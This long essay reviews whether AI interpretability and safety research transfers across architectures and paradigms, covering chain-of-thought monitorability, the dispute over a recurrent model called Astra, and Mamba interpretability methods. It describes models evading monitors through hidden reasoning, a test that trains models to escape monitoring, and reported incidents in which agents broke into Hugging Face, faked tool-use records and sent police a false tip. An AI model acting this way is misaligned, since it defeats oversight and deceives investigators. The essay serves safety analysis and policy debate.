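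A formula that accepts any vector may still produce features that nobody can interpret. Hua gives three reasons to expect interpretable ones. One is that sparsity reflects the world, since an AI translating a recipe doesn't need what it knows about tax law. Mixture-of-experts models offer some support for this because they perform well while using a small share of their parameters for each token, though an expert is much broader than a single concept. Another reason is that people can follow a handful of active components more easily than thousands. That explains why researchers want a sparse description, but it isn't evidence that a new system has one.

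The remaining reason is the natural representation hypothesis, the idea that different AIs trained on the same world learn similar representations. If it is true, researchers who can't interpret a component of a new system could translate it into the concepts of a language model they already understand. They might also train a language model to describe the new system's activations in English. Hua is less confident that steering will transfer, and says there is no comparable principled reason to expect it to.

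### How similar the representations would have to be

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, made a closely related claim, the Platonic representation hypothesis. They reported that as vision and language models grow, they increasingly agree on which items are close together and which are far apart. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026) describes later work that traced part of this agreement to how researchers measured it, but found that models still agreed on which concepts are close neighbours. That may be enough to suggest a label for an unfamiliar feature, but translating whole activations probably requires more agreement.

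*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2026 essay, accepts that models converge but argues that the convergence may be fragile. It draws an analogy with evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because both need to swim fast, but both also have backbones. Squid, which hunt in the same water without a backbone, look very different. AI systems may likewise form the same concepts only while they share some feature of their design or training.

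The essay's main example is image classifiers. A standard classifier labels ordinary photographs as a person would, but a change that the person barely notices can make it label an apple as a toaster. Classifiers that researchers trained on several resolutions of each image at once were harder to fool, and the changes that did fool them made sense to people. For instance, the change that turned a cloud into a mountain added a dark outline and used the white of the cloud as snow. The two kinds of classifier had learned different concepts, but ordinary photographs didn't reveal the difference.

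The same could happen with a safety tool. A feature for deception, translated from a transformer, might match the new system's behaviour on ordinary text but fail once training rewards the system for avoiding detection. The risk is probably smaller for hybrid models, because they learn to predict much the same text as transformers. An AI that learned to act before it learned about the world would have less in common with transformers.

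### Help from aligned language models

Indirect transfer doesn't require the new system to have representations similar to a language model's. Hua expects language models to do much of the work of building whatever replaces them. If they are misaligned, they could sabotage safety research or give the successor their own goals. They would also have to try hard on problems where people can't easily check the results, and admit when they have failed. Language models that people have good reason to trust could also monitor the new system.

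Shah and colleagues call a similar process bootstrapping, in which aligned AI systems design later ones and align them better than people could. They stress that only training an aligned model makes this possible. Control measures may stop a misaligned model from causing severe harm, but they don't make it do its best work, and people may not notice if it sabotages novel research. Control therefore looks weak on indirect transfer, though it looks strong on direct transfer because it assumes so little about the AI. The reverse may be true of research on aligning current models.

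Bootstrapping could pass on mistakes, because a slightly misaligned model may produce a successor that is no better. It could also correct them, since a more capable model can search more widely for situations in which its successor would misbehave. Bootstrapping requires language models to become good at safety research before the new system arrives. Hua acknowledges that better-aligned models may also speed up work on the new system's capabilities. Shah and colleagues expect AI to accelerate safety and capabilities research at similar rates at first, because both involve tasks such as running experiments and building datasets. They don't predict which will speed up more in the longer term, but say that safety may need extra investment if capabilities research advances faster.

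## The view that research on current internals may be lost

Being able to rerun a method on a new model is of little use if that model no longer has the problem the method addresses. A 2018 essay on the "paradigmatic gap" raised this doubt about much of the safety research of the time. Its author had just attended an AI safety workshop where many people assumed that technical work on existing systems would also help with far more powerful ones. For example, Jan Leike and colleagues had very powerful agents in mind when they published a set of tiny simulated worlds in 2017 for testing whether a learning agent behaves safely.

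The author's historical example is New York, which had more than a hundred thousand horses in the 1890s. Their manure attracted flies that spread typhoid, and in dry weather it turned to dust and polluted the air. A planner could have limited the number of horses, which would have stalled the city's growth, or found better ways to clean up after them. Factories made glue and fertiliser from the carcasses, and carts took manure to designated blocks. Eventually electric trolleys and cars replaced the horses. Cars brought exhaust fumes and made drunk driving far more dangerous, which a planner in 1890 could hardly have foreseen.

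Safety work can therefore become useless because the problem disappears, as horse manure did, or because the problem needs a different solution. Runaway horses injured people and so do cars, but airbags don't resemble anything people used to protect themselves from horses. The author concluded that bets on present safety work should reflect researchers' confidence in the present paradigm, meaning the tools and procedures engineers use to build AI.

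The essay lists nine features of machine learning that might not last, including training a system before deploying it, learning by small adjustments along a gradient, and using models with a fixed set of parameters. The author expected most of the nine to be obsolete within decades, but called this an intuition. None of the nine is a network architecture, and the hybrid and mixture-of-experts models of 2026 still have the three features named above.

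Leike and another safety researcher later went through the list with an audience, as the co-host recounts in *Discussion on the machine learning approach to AI safety*. They drew a different lesson from the horses. Brakes, stop lights and seat belts would have made carriages safer and been useful for cars too. Leike suggested that someone planning for extremely fast horses could have thought of roads without pedestrians. The same exercise might have raised false alarms, such as fears that high speed would harm the body, but they considered that an acceptable drawback. They also noted that much safety work is about choosing a good objective for an AI, which doesn't depend on gradients or fixed parameters.

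Both lessons are sound because they apply to different kinds of research on internals. Researchers could still test an explanation by switching off parts of a network if the architecture changed, but a list of the attention heads in one circuit is more closely tied to the transformer.

### Principles that outlast a paradigm

John Wentworth, who does theoretical research on alignment, turned the worry into advice in *Look For Principles Which Will Carry Over To The Next Paradigm* (2022). His model is a theorem that the mathematician Emmy Noether published in 1918, which links symmetries in the laws of physics to quantities that stay constant. In classical mechanics, a function $L$ of a particle's position $x$ and velocity $\dot{x}$ determines its motion through

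$$\frac{d}{dt}\frac{\partial L}{\partial \dot{x}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x}$$

If shifting everything to the left or right makes no difference to $L$, the right-hand side is zero, so the momentum $\partial L/\partial \dot{x}$ never changes. Noether's proof did not carry over to quantum mechanics, which has a different equation for the average momentum:

$$\frac{d\langle P\rangle}{dt} = \frac{i}{\hbar}\,\langle HP - PH\rangle$$

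Here $H$ and $P$ are the operators for energy and momentum. When a shift in position leaves $H$ unchanged, $HP = PH$ and the average momentum is again constant. Physicists needed a new proof, but the principle that symmetries imply conserved quantities still held.

Wentworth looks for principles that are simple and general enough to survive a change of paradigm. He needs them first because there are too many possible next paradigms to choose among without them. He also thinks people overestimate how long paradigms last. The start-ups where he worked typically had about two years to show results but replaced most of their code within one, so it made sense to spend the first year on things that would outlast the code, such as knowledge about users. In the ten years before he wrote, AI research had moved from image classifiers to image generators and then to language models. He expected the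 next paradigm in less than five years.

Wentworth's cautionary example is the team led by Chris Olah, which did well-known interpretability work on image networks. He thought the team had restarted from almost nothing when it turned to transformers, and would have to do so again after the next shift in architecture. A reader of the essay replied that the team had made fast progress on transformers because its skills and principles carried over, citing the idea of circuits and the expectation that different networks learn similar ones.

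The history in Barez and colleagues' 2026 survey supports both of them. Circuits research began in convolutional networks, which process images with small local filters. But researchers developed many of the field's defining techniques specifically for the residual streams, attention and feed-forward blocks of transformers. The idea of a circuit carried over from images to text, whereas knowing which parts of an image network detect edges doesn't help researchers understand a language model. Wentworth advised Olah to look for tools that work on both kinds of network. Researchers can now run a similar test within a single hybrid model by trying a tool on both its attention layers and its linear layers.

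The five-year period in Wentworth's forecast ends in early 2027. No architecture has replaced the transformer as completely as it replaced earlier language models, though developers have changed many of its parts. They have made larger changes to how they train and use models, with the rise of reasoning models and agents. If those changes count as a new paradigm, Wentworth's forecast was about right. They also disrupted interpretability research fairly little, because reasoning models still have activations to study, and their written reasoning gave safety researchers something new to monitor.

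### Do small results add up?

In a later exchange on LessWrong, Wentworth went further and argued that nearly every field has a hard central problem, and that if the current paradigm cannot solve it, progress on smaller problems within that paradigm is unlikely to help the one that eventually does. He said small improvements are enough in deep learning today only because earlier researchers solved its central problem. He considered it extremely obvious that AI safety would change paradigms before superintelligence.

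A commenter disagreed, arguing that most productive work in a field consists of small steps, even when an earlier breakthrough made them possible. People may also already have the solution to the central problem without noticing, as many did with deep learning, so betting on existing methods can be reasonable even when they don't look sufficient. The commenter also doubted that a new paradigm would arrive, or be needed, before AI could do all the research. In that case, current methods would need to last only until people could safely hand the research over to AI.

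Wentworth replied that people would still need to understand what generalises beyond the current paradigm. Otherwise an AI could give them alignment research that looks good but fails in the next paradigm, and they wouldn't notice. The commenter thought people could decide whether to trust the AI by examining its judgement on other matters. The commenter also suggested that developers could keep using deep learning after something more competitive appeared, so that existing safety tools would still apply. Wentworth accepted that someone could try this but thought it very unlikely.

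The commenter estimated that careful use of current strategies, with a lot of experimentation, might reduce the risk from handing over to superintelligence to perhaps 25%, but was open to arguments for a much lower figure.

If the commenter is right about the timing, a small result about current models is useful if it helps people decide whether to trust the models that will build their successors, even if it doesn't apply to the successors themselves. Wentworth's argument is stronger if people still have to do much of the research after the paradigm changes, or if they can't judge an AI's work without understanding the successor models.

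### What two surveys leave open

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) found that the vast majority of research in the field had covered three families of models: convolutional image networks, text models based on BERT, and text models based on GPT. Since BERT and GPT are both transformers, almost everything the field knew about language models came from one architecture. Sharkey and colleagues therefore warned that researchers were not separating facts about transformers from facts about neural networks in general, and noted that future frontier models might use other architectures.

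Nearly two years later, Barez and colleagues still treat the question as open. They consider the field's aims largely independent of architecture, but not its usual methods. Researchers have adapted steering vectors, knowledge editing and some circuit analysis to state-space models, with varying success. They know much less about how a recurrent state stores and updates information, or how to trace a cause through successive updates.

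Many studies measure a model's behaviour by a single next token, such as whether it begins its answer to a malicious request with "yes" or "no". Diffusion language models fill in many positions at once, so researchers would need a different measure for them.

This shows that the research has lagged behind the models, but not that findings about transformers fail in other architectures. When Barez and colleagues published their survey in November 2026, developers had already released large hybrid models such as Qwen3.5.

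Findings can also fail without any change of architecture. Barez and colleagues describe a series of studies of small networks that learned group operations, which are rules for combining mathematical objects such as rotations. One team explained the algorithm the networks had learned. Another found this explanation incomplete and proposed a different one. A third showed that both were incomplete and gave a broader account that included them. When a finding doesn't transfer, researchers should therefore check whether it was right about the original model before they blame the new architecture.

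### Architecture, paradigm and capability

A change of architecture alters the parts of a network, as when Alibaba replaced softmax attention in most layers of Qwen3.5, while a change of paradigm alters how people build AI, for example if they stop relying on learning. AI can also become more capable without either kind of change. When Wentworth's readers asked whether he meant paradigms in AI or in alignment research, he said both. *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* (2024) reports that he guessed "maybe 3" when its author asked him how many paradigms alignment research was from the right one. New ideas about alignment could therefore make old work obsolete even if the models stayed the same.

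Suppose researchers have trained a probe to detect lying in a standard transformer. If the architecture changes, they will probably have to retrain and retest the probe. If the paradigm changes, the new system may not have activations. If the same transformer becomes far more capable, they can still run the probe, but they may no longer be able to tell which of the model's statements are lies, in which case they would be unable to check or retrain the probe.

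*AI Paradigms and AI Safety* also distinguishes the artefacts people build from the techniques they use to build them. An agent that resists being switched off is dangerous whatever technique produced it. But the remedy may depend on the technique, so if the technique changes, the problem can remain even though earlier research on solving it no longer applies.

Paul Christiano worries mainly about AI becoming more capable. In a post explaining why he returned in 2026 to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, he guessed a 20–30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. Developers can penalise bad behaviour only when they detect it, so training may produce a model that still seeks reward but hides how it gets it. Oversight may fail once people can't recognise a malicious action even when someone points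 it out. Evaluations and interpretability might reveal the problem without providing a way to fix it. Christiano expects these failures to be correlated, so using several methods may provide less protection than it seems.

This argument depends little on new architectures. Christiano sees a difference in capability, but no conceptual gap, between a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face (a platform for sharing AI models) to get reward and one that tries to take over the US government. He suspects that AI will change less between now and broadly superhuman systems than it did over the past ten years.

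Christiano's record partly supports him. In 2016, before the transformer existed, he described how people might build very capable AI without new ideas about how intelligence works. The 2018 essay used that article as an example of the assumption in doubt. Christiano now considers the article a good description of AI in 2026, so his general account of how developers would build AI remained accurate after the architecture changed. But the article was about large networks and reinforcement learning, not particular components, so it is weak evidence that findings about components last.

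ARC's own research would depend less on architecture, because it rests on the hypothesis that every computation, from a billiard-ball simulation to a language model, has a good explanation. ARC aims to explain a network's behaviour well enough to predict what it will do on new kinds of input. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its human researchers obsolete.

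There is less reason to expect a change of paradigm than a change of architecture. Qwen3.5 has much more in common with Llama 3 than a car has with a horse, since both models have a residual stream and learn from large amounts of text. One of Leike's listeners argued that if there are many ways to build general AI, the approach with the most money and effort behind it is the most likely to succeed. Google DeepMind's safety plan relies on a similar argument. In *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*, an outside commentator finds the plan's case for the current paradigm convincing but thinks the plan should express more uncertainty.

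Google DeepMind also has a reason to study current systems even if the paradigm may not last. Very capable AI could arrive soon, probably through current methods, and developers would then need safety measures ready to use. If current methods stall, much of the research will matter less, but the danger will also be less pressing. The strategy fares worst if a new paradigm overtakes the current one before researchers can adapt.

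That reasoning applies better to work on training and oversight than to detailed findings about internals. Findings about a circuit made of attention heads could be useless for the next model, even if that model is trained on the same data, by the same method and for the same purpose.

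## The view that developers should keep to architectures that can be overseen

Some researchers think developers should consider safety when they choose an architecture. The two earlier views are about what happens after that choice, when safety researchers have to repeat their work or lose it. On this third view, a developer who adopts a design that removes a safeguard should have to show that the model can still be overseen. Outsiders usually see neither the design nor the company's tests, so they are badly placed to show that it can't be.

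The chain of thought is the main safeguard at stake. Mixture-of-experts layers may make a map of a model's internals unreliable, but the main proposals don't include giving them up for that reason. Recurrent depth worries people more because it could let a model plan something harmful without writing the plan down.

### What the 2025 position paper asked for

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning behind this view. A standard transformer's limited depth forces it to write out long calculations, and people can usually read the text because the model learned to write from human language. Serious sabotage probably takes long planning, so a monitor that reads the text has a chance of catching it. Models also tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, but later training could remove this habit. If a design allowed long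 reasoning in the activations, overseers could rely only on the habit.

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to build tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the reports that accompany new models), and weigh them when deciding what to train and deploy. Their wording on architecture is mild. Developers "might consider whether to proceed" with a new design whose chain of thought can't be monitored, and should explain their decision in the system card if they deploy the model. They don't call for a ban or say how much monitorability is enough, and they warn against unconditional promises because training that directly shapes a model's reasoning might improve alignment enough to outweigh the loss of monitorability.

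The paper has 41 authors, including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute. Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever, John Schulman and Samuel Bowman endorsed it. They all spoke for themselves, so no company made a commitment. Jakub Pachocki, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo were among the authors, but they took different sides a year later when the news about GPT-6 Astra broke. The paper's mild wording probably made it easier for so many people to agree, but it also gave them little to hold OpenAI to.

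### The dispute over Astra

Hashim reported that Greenblatt, who works at the non-profit AI safety group Redwood Research, wrote that if the report of recurrent depth in Astra was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), an essay that collects many of the reactions, gives the reasons. Greenblatt thought that Astra's recurrence was probably limited and worried more about what would follow if developers scaled it up. Greenblatt had helped to investigate a break-in that summer, in which OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems. The investigators relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning. The agents had also faked records of their own tool use, and Greenblatt argued that with extensive hidden reasoning they could have made up an elaborate false account of what happened.

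Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, was also alarmed at first. When Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, Kokotajlo thanked him for keeping it low. But Kokotajlo thought developers were already in something of a race to the bottom on monitorability, and urged Pachocki to help set up an industry-wide standard with proper technical specifications.

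In a reply quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, Greenblatt told Pachocki that the figure would also fit a model with a "dial" currently set to a low depth. Greenblatt asked whether OpenAI could easily deploy Astra with far more loops, perhaps after a little fine-tuning, and whether its hidden reasoning was already better than the trend predicted. The first worry has some basis, because Huginn, a research model with 3.5 billion parameters, could use 64 loops effectively after training even though it rarely ran that many during training. An ordinary transformer has no such dial, since its developers fix the number of layers before training.

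OpenAI's fuller answer came on 6 September. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, called chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's primary bet for checking how alignment generalises, and admitted that the company's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing". Pachocki gave three causes:

- Models now mix reasoning with messages and tool use, which developers have to supervise.
- They are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
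- They can do more without writing anything.

Architecture isn't on the list, but Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* says the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant cause of Astra's lower monitorability. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. This doesn't show that looping caused Astra's decline, but it means that a developer who wants to keep models monitorable has to watch the architecture as well as the training.

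### Redwood's disclosure proposal

The dispute was hard to settle because outsiders had only one number from OpenAI and an anonymous account of the design. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability*, published on 10 September 2026, sets out what companies should tell outsiders in future.

Companies would begin by reporting the opaque serial depth of every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of dependent computation a model can perform without writing readable text. Prototypes that never leave the company would count too, partly because a design is easier to abandon early. The public would see the rough spread of depths, preferably as multiples of the depth of an open-weight model. Had Pachocki compared Astra with the largest Llama 3 instead of GPT-4,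 for example, anyone could have worked out roughly how deep Astra is.

An outside evaluator would check these figures without needing to see the architecture. Redwood suggests that the evaluator could interview employees and give them a way to report false statements. The company would also publish how it calculates the figures, with trade secrets removed, and apply the same method to open-weight models so that others could compare the results. These checks are weaker than inspecting the code, since the people interviewed may not know about every prototype, but they would still make a false figure risky for a company where many engineers know the design.

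Measuring depth alone could miss a lot of hidden communication, because agents might pass activations or parts of their KV caches to one another instead of text while adding little depth. Redwood therefore wants companies to describe in general terms how their agents communicate and store shared memories. It also suggests comparing a model's scores with and without written reasoning. If a new design raises the score without written reasoning by much more, relative to the overall score, than past improvements did, the model is probably doing more of its thinking unseen.

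The next step is to share evidence about monitorability itself. Outside experts would receive the company's unredacted test results, check that the company had described them accurately, run their own experiments and publish what they found, again without trade secrets. They might do this every six months and whenever a new design greatly increases depth. In one suggested test, a model gets an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and tries to complete the side task without a monitor noticing. Testers first tell the model to avoid being caught, then look for the prompt that works best, and finally train the model to evade the monitor, because a model that only receives instructions might deliberately do badly.

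Each company would also publish a policy on architecture, stating which designs it thinks could weaken monitoring, what evidence would show that a particular design doesn't, and how it will trade performance against monitorability. Redwood wants companies to disclose how much they invest in such designs too, for instance as a rough share of research computing. The policy requirement is the part of the proposal that comes closest to putting the burden of proof on the developer, although each company would set its own standard of proof.

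Depth has the advantage that a company can calculate it before training starts, when the design is still easy to change, while tests of monitorability need a trained model. But under a depth limit, a company could still train a shallow model in a way that makes its written reasoning misleading, so Redwood wants evidence from both depth and monitorability tests.

### Audits, the EU code and accountability

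Dean Ball, who has joined OpenAI, thought the talk of hidden reasoning in Astra was a false alarm, but he too concluded that laboratories need outside checks. Investors don't argue on social media about what a public company earned, because auditors check its accounts. Ball wants legislation under which independent experts would similarly examine laboratories' architectural decisions and report candidly to the government and the public. Pachocki also wants companies' voluntary safety policies to become mandatory standards that auditors, governments or international bodies enforce. So people at OpenAI and their critics largely agree on outside checks, but they disagree more about what companies should do before such laws exist. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that governments are moving too slowly for developers to wait, and that explicit voluntary commitments have to come first. In Astra's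 system card, OpenAI promises not to accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new evidence of alignment, but the essay criticizes it for not stating the limit.

Some of this may already be required in Europe. Constantin (2026) writes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI turns the reporting that the 2025 paper recommended into a filing to the EU's AI Office. It is less clear how much a developer must report about an architectural change whose effect on monitoring is disputed, as it is with Astra. A filing to a regulator would also do less than Redwood wants, because other scientists couldn't necessarily use it, and the developer would not have to avoid the design it reported.

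O'Keefe and Winter (2026) make a legal case for the third view in *Suspicious Minds*, published by the legal site Lawfare in November. They argue that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers must not sacrifice scrutability for gains in capability. They start from the incidents of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face and a false tip that Anthropic's agents submitted to a real police department. Investigators of such incidents would lose evidence if they could not examine an agent's reasoning. Tool records, if genuine, show that an agent sent the tip, but not whether it was trying to deceive the police or believed it was in a simulation. A court deciding how careless the developer had been might also need to know this.

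### Would competitors follow?

The most common objection is that a developer who gives up a useful design will lose ground to others who don't. *Astra is hard to monitor* puts this in economic terms. A readable chain of thought benefits the developer, but it also protects everyone else, so developers left to themselves will sacrifice too much of it. Suppose a design is worth $b$ to its developer and causes expected harm $h$, of which the developer bears a share $s$. A self-interested developer adopts the design whenever $b > sh$, so it will also adopt designs for which

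$$sh < b < h$$

even though they do more harm than good. If competitors adopt the design, refusing it costs more, which raises $b$ for everyone still holding out.

Some of the replies involve changing these quantities. Liability and mandatory standards, for example, would raise $s$. Micah Carroll, a safety researcher at OpenAI, expects monitorability and control to become a bottleneck for responsible developers soon. He thinks shared limits are in everyone's interest because nobody wants very capable models that can do severe damage undetected. The bottleneck helps only if it holds developers back before something goes badly wrong.

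The benefit $b$ may also be smaller than it looks. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* points out that the larger looped models in published research use fewer loops. Huginn averaged 32 in training, ByteDance's Ouro uses four, and Loopie, the largest at 20 billion parameters, uses two. These figures are only suggestive, because the essay's author took them from an AI model's summary and had not read most of the papers. If a small number of loops is the efficient choice, developers would give up little by following a norm against deep looping, and competitors would have little reason to break it. But if hundreds of loops turn out to work at Astra's scale, the norm will be much harder to keep in the case where it matters most.

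False beliefs about competitors can also start a race. Pachocki said he answered the first reports to prevent a race that "confused reporting" might set off, and Carroll made the same point. Verified figures for depth would help, since a company could see that its rivals had not gone further than they claimed.

### Efficiency and trade secrets

Developers who gave up recurrent depth would need larger or more expensive models to get the same performance. This disadvantage is probably smaller than the gains NVIDIA's small model made from extra loops suggest, because a developer could train a deeper ordinary model instead, though it would need more memory.

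A norm that limited depth but allowed looping could keep much of the saving. Running 32 layers twice gives about the same depth as running 64 layers once, and there is no obvious reason why the looped model should be harder to monitor. Developers would give up only the extra hidden reasoning. But the limit would have to be fairly tight to have much effect. Redwood Research estimates that even a doubling of depth equals years of growth in conventional models.

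Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued that publishing technical methods spreads frontier capabilities, so the public interest in any particular disclosure should be extraordinary. Redwood Research concedes that its proposal would share some intellectual property but considers the public interest strong enough to justify it. The risk depends largely on how detailed the disclosure is. A competitor could learn from a rough multiple of Llama 3's depth that a company had found depth useful, but not how it had kept training stable or which layers it looped. Achiam's objection is stronger against disclosing the architectural details that some critics wanted after the Astra report.

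### Protecting a safeguard that may fade anyway

Achiam's deeper objection was that the chain of thought is too brittle to build a safety strategy around, and that any strategy requiring it to stay legible will eventually fail. OpenAI's November study partly supports this. It found that models that predict text better also reason better without a chain of thought, and concluded that models will become harder to monitor as they scale. Monitoring could therefore get worse for other reasons even if every developer followed a norm against recurrent depth. The norm might even do harm if it made people feel safer than they were.

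Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that developers should not break a useful tool early just because it will eventually fail, particularly if they have no replacement. Shavit also disputed that the method is unsound, arguing that researchers can measure how far to rely on it. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, was not very worried about a model with twice the effective depth of GPT-4, but called the chain of thought the best current tool for safety and feared that developers would gradually move to models with many loops.

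Achiam is probably right about the long run, but that supports funding other methods and does little to justify adopting deep recurrence now. If scale is already reducing the margin for oversight, developers have less room to reduce it further by changing the architecture. The case for restraint would weaken if another form of oversight became good enough. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon predicted that monitoring based on a model's internals would match or beat chain-of-thought monitoring within a year. Greenblatt doubted that such methods would work well by then, and noted that they could also outperform chain-of-thought monitoring because the chain of thought had lost nearly all its value.

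## Whether findings about attention heads and caches survive

Monitoring a model's internals can replace chain-of-thought monitoring only if researchers still understand those internals after the architecture changes. Their findings about attention heads and cache entries are the most likely to stop applying, because three quarters of the layers in a model such as Qwen3.5 have neither. The induction circuit is a good first test of whether such findings carry over, since researchers have traced it both in transformers and in Mamba, which has no attention heads.

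### The induction circuit

Suppose a model has read the tokens A B C A. If the text is repeating, the next token is B. Transformers typically predict the B using two attention heads in different layers.

A previous-token head attends, at every position, to the token just before it and copies that token's identity into the residual stream. If a text contains the tokens A B C and later A again, the stream at B records that A came before it. An induction head in a later layer uses this information. At the second A, its query matches keys that record a preceding A. The key at B matches, so the head puts most of its attention there and copies back a value that identifies B. The final matrix turns this value into a high score for B. Once the model has output B, the same two heads find C, because the stream at C records that B came before it.

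The induction-head circuit works for any pair of tokens, so a model can use it to repeat an unfamiliar name or variable. Researchers have also linked it to in-context learning, which is learning a task from examples in the prompt. They disagree about how directly induction heads contribute, as Trott (2025) notes in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*.

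Neither step strictly needs softmax attention. Copying from one position back is a fixed, local operation. Retrieving B needs a memory that can return whatever followed an earlier A. A linear layer that stores products of keys and values can do that too, though less precisely.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Universality* that a Mamba model with 130 million parameters does roughly this. They ran it on sequences of this kind, replaced activations along one route at a time with those from an altered text such as A D C A, and measured how far the score for B fell. The state of layer 17, out of 24, mattered most, while layer 20 had a weaker effect and the other layers had hardly any.

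In this example, layer 17 stored the important information when the model read C, one position after B. Each Mamba layer has a short convolution that combines the current token's vector with those of the three tokens before it. At C, the convolution merged A and B and passed the result to the state, from which the model could retrieve B when it reached the second A. The convolution therefore serves as the previous-token head, and the state as the induction head.

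Mamba could in principle store the pair as soon as it reads B, and Wang, Ge and colleagues could not explain the one-position delay, which they call "off-by-one". They also acknowledge that their comparison is qualitative, since they did not measure how similar the two circuits are. A researcher who wants to intervene in a transformer can switch off a single induction head, whereas the state of Mamba's layer 17 probably also holds a lot of information unrelated to repetition.

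### Cutting a token out of the cache

Many findings about transformers come from hiding part of the text from the model. Suppose a model completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". To test whether the last token gets the answer from "Beats Music", a researcher can use a method called attention knockout, setting the attention scores between those positions to minus infinity in some layers so that softmax gives them a weight of zero. If "Apple" becomes much less likely, the model was using that connection.

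Researchers can also use a knockout on a whole sentence. For example, they could stop a model's final answer from attending to one sentence in its chain of thought, to test whether the model used what it wrote there. Another option is to edit the cache by deleting the sentence's keys and values or replacing them with those from another text. Deleting them hides the sentence from every later token, while a knockout can hide it from just one.

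These cuts are imperfect even in a transformer, though the researcher at least knows where to make them. Later tokens' cache entries may already contain the hidden token's information. Softmax weights must also sum to one, so if the hidden token had 40% of the weight, each remaining weight grows by two thirds.

### Why a fixed-size state has no entry to cut

In a simple linear layer, the state fades by a factor $g$ at each step and gains the product of the new key and value:

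$$S_t = g\,S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^{\top}$$

The same formula gives $S_{t-1}$ in terms of $S_{t-2}$, and so on. Substituting all the way back to the first token gives

$$S_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} g^{\,t-i}\,k_i v_i^{\top}$$

The layer reads the state with a query $q_t$, so its output is

$$o_t = S_t^{\top} q_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} g^{\,t-i}\,(q_t\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

The weight on token $i$ is therefore $g^{t-i}(q_t\cdot k_i)$. With $g = 0.9$, the dot product for a token ten steps back is multiplied by $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. If that dot product is 2, the weight is about 0.70. Fifty steps back, the same match would have a weight of only 0.01. With $g = 0.99$, the weight at fifty steps would still be about 1.2, so a layer that needs to retain a name for several paragraphs must have $g$ very close to 1.

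Although every token has a weight in this formula, the layer stores only the sum. If keys and values were single numbers, a state of 5 could come from 2 + 3 or from 1 + 4. A matrix can keep more items separate, but if its keys have 128 numbers each, at most 128 of them can be at right angles to one another. In a text of thousands of tokens, the keys overlap and the stored values mix, so someone who has only the state cannot find the part that came from "dogs".

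A researcher who runs the model can do better by recording each key and value as the layer computes it. Subtracting $g^{t-i}k_i v_i^{\top}$ from the state then removes exactly token $i$'s contribution. In one respect this is cleaner than removing a token from a transformer's attention, because there is no softmax to rescale the weights on the other tokens.

The Gated DeltaNet layers in Qwen3.5 complicate the sum, because each new token corrects what the state already holds. Expanding their update rule gives token $i$ the weight

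$$\beta_i\, q_t^{\top} M_t M_{t-1}\cdots M_{i+1}\, k_i, \qquad M_j = \alpha_j\,(I - \beta_j k_j k_j^{\top})$$

Each $M_j$ weakens whatever the state holds in the direction of key $k_j$. If the keys have length one and $\beta_j = 1$, a later token with the same key as token $i$ erases token $i$'s value completely. How much of a token's value remains in the state therefore depends on the content of every token after it, as well as on the distance.

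### Hidden attention in Mamba

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, carried out this kind of expansion for Mamba. Mamba processes each channel, or coordinate of its internal vector, with a separate small state. In one channel, the weight that position $i$ gives to an earlier position $j$ is

$$\tilde{\alpha}_{i,j} = C_i\left(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i}\bar{A}_k\right)\bar{B}_j$$

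$C_i$ acts like a query and $\bar{B}_j$ like a key. The product in the middle replaces $g^{i-j}$ because Mamba computes a new rate of forgetting at every token, so one token can nearly clear the state while another leaves it almost unchanged.

The result is a table of weights between tokens, like the one an attention head produces, except that the weights can be negative and don't sum to one. There are also far more tables, since a small vision version of Mamba has 384 channels per layer, while a comparable transformer has 3 heads. Each channel's table is also a sum over the coordinates of its state. Ali and colleagues averaged the tables over channels to map which parts of an image had led to a classification, and these maps scored about as well as similar maps for transformers. But averaging hides what information each channel carried, which is necessary for a circuit analysis.

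In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), Sharma, Atkinson and Bau tried to use the recovered weights for a knockout, subtracting one token's contribution from a later token's output. The model could often still use information from that token because the short convolution covers four tokens. The three tokens after "Beats", for example, also carry some information about "Beats" into the state. The researchers could not subtract these traces exactly because the layer applies a non-linear function after the convolution.

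The researchers settled for a coarser method, replacing a token's activations with an average before the convolution. In tests on 700 facts, they found that Mamba passes on information about the subject of a sentence in layers 43 to 48, among others, much as attention does in GPT models. But because the method hides a token from all later tokens, they could not isolate the information passed to the final token in particular.

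In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) set individual hidden-attention weights to zero across nine consecutive layers, using 672 facts that Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and GPT-2 all completed correctly. In every model, blocking information flow from the subject to the final token in the late-middle layers made the right answer much less likely. The newer transformers Llama 3 and Mistral showed the same pattern.

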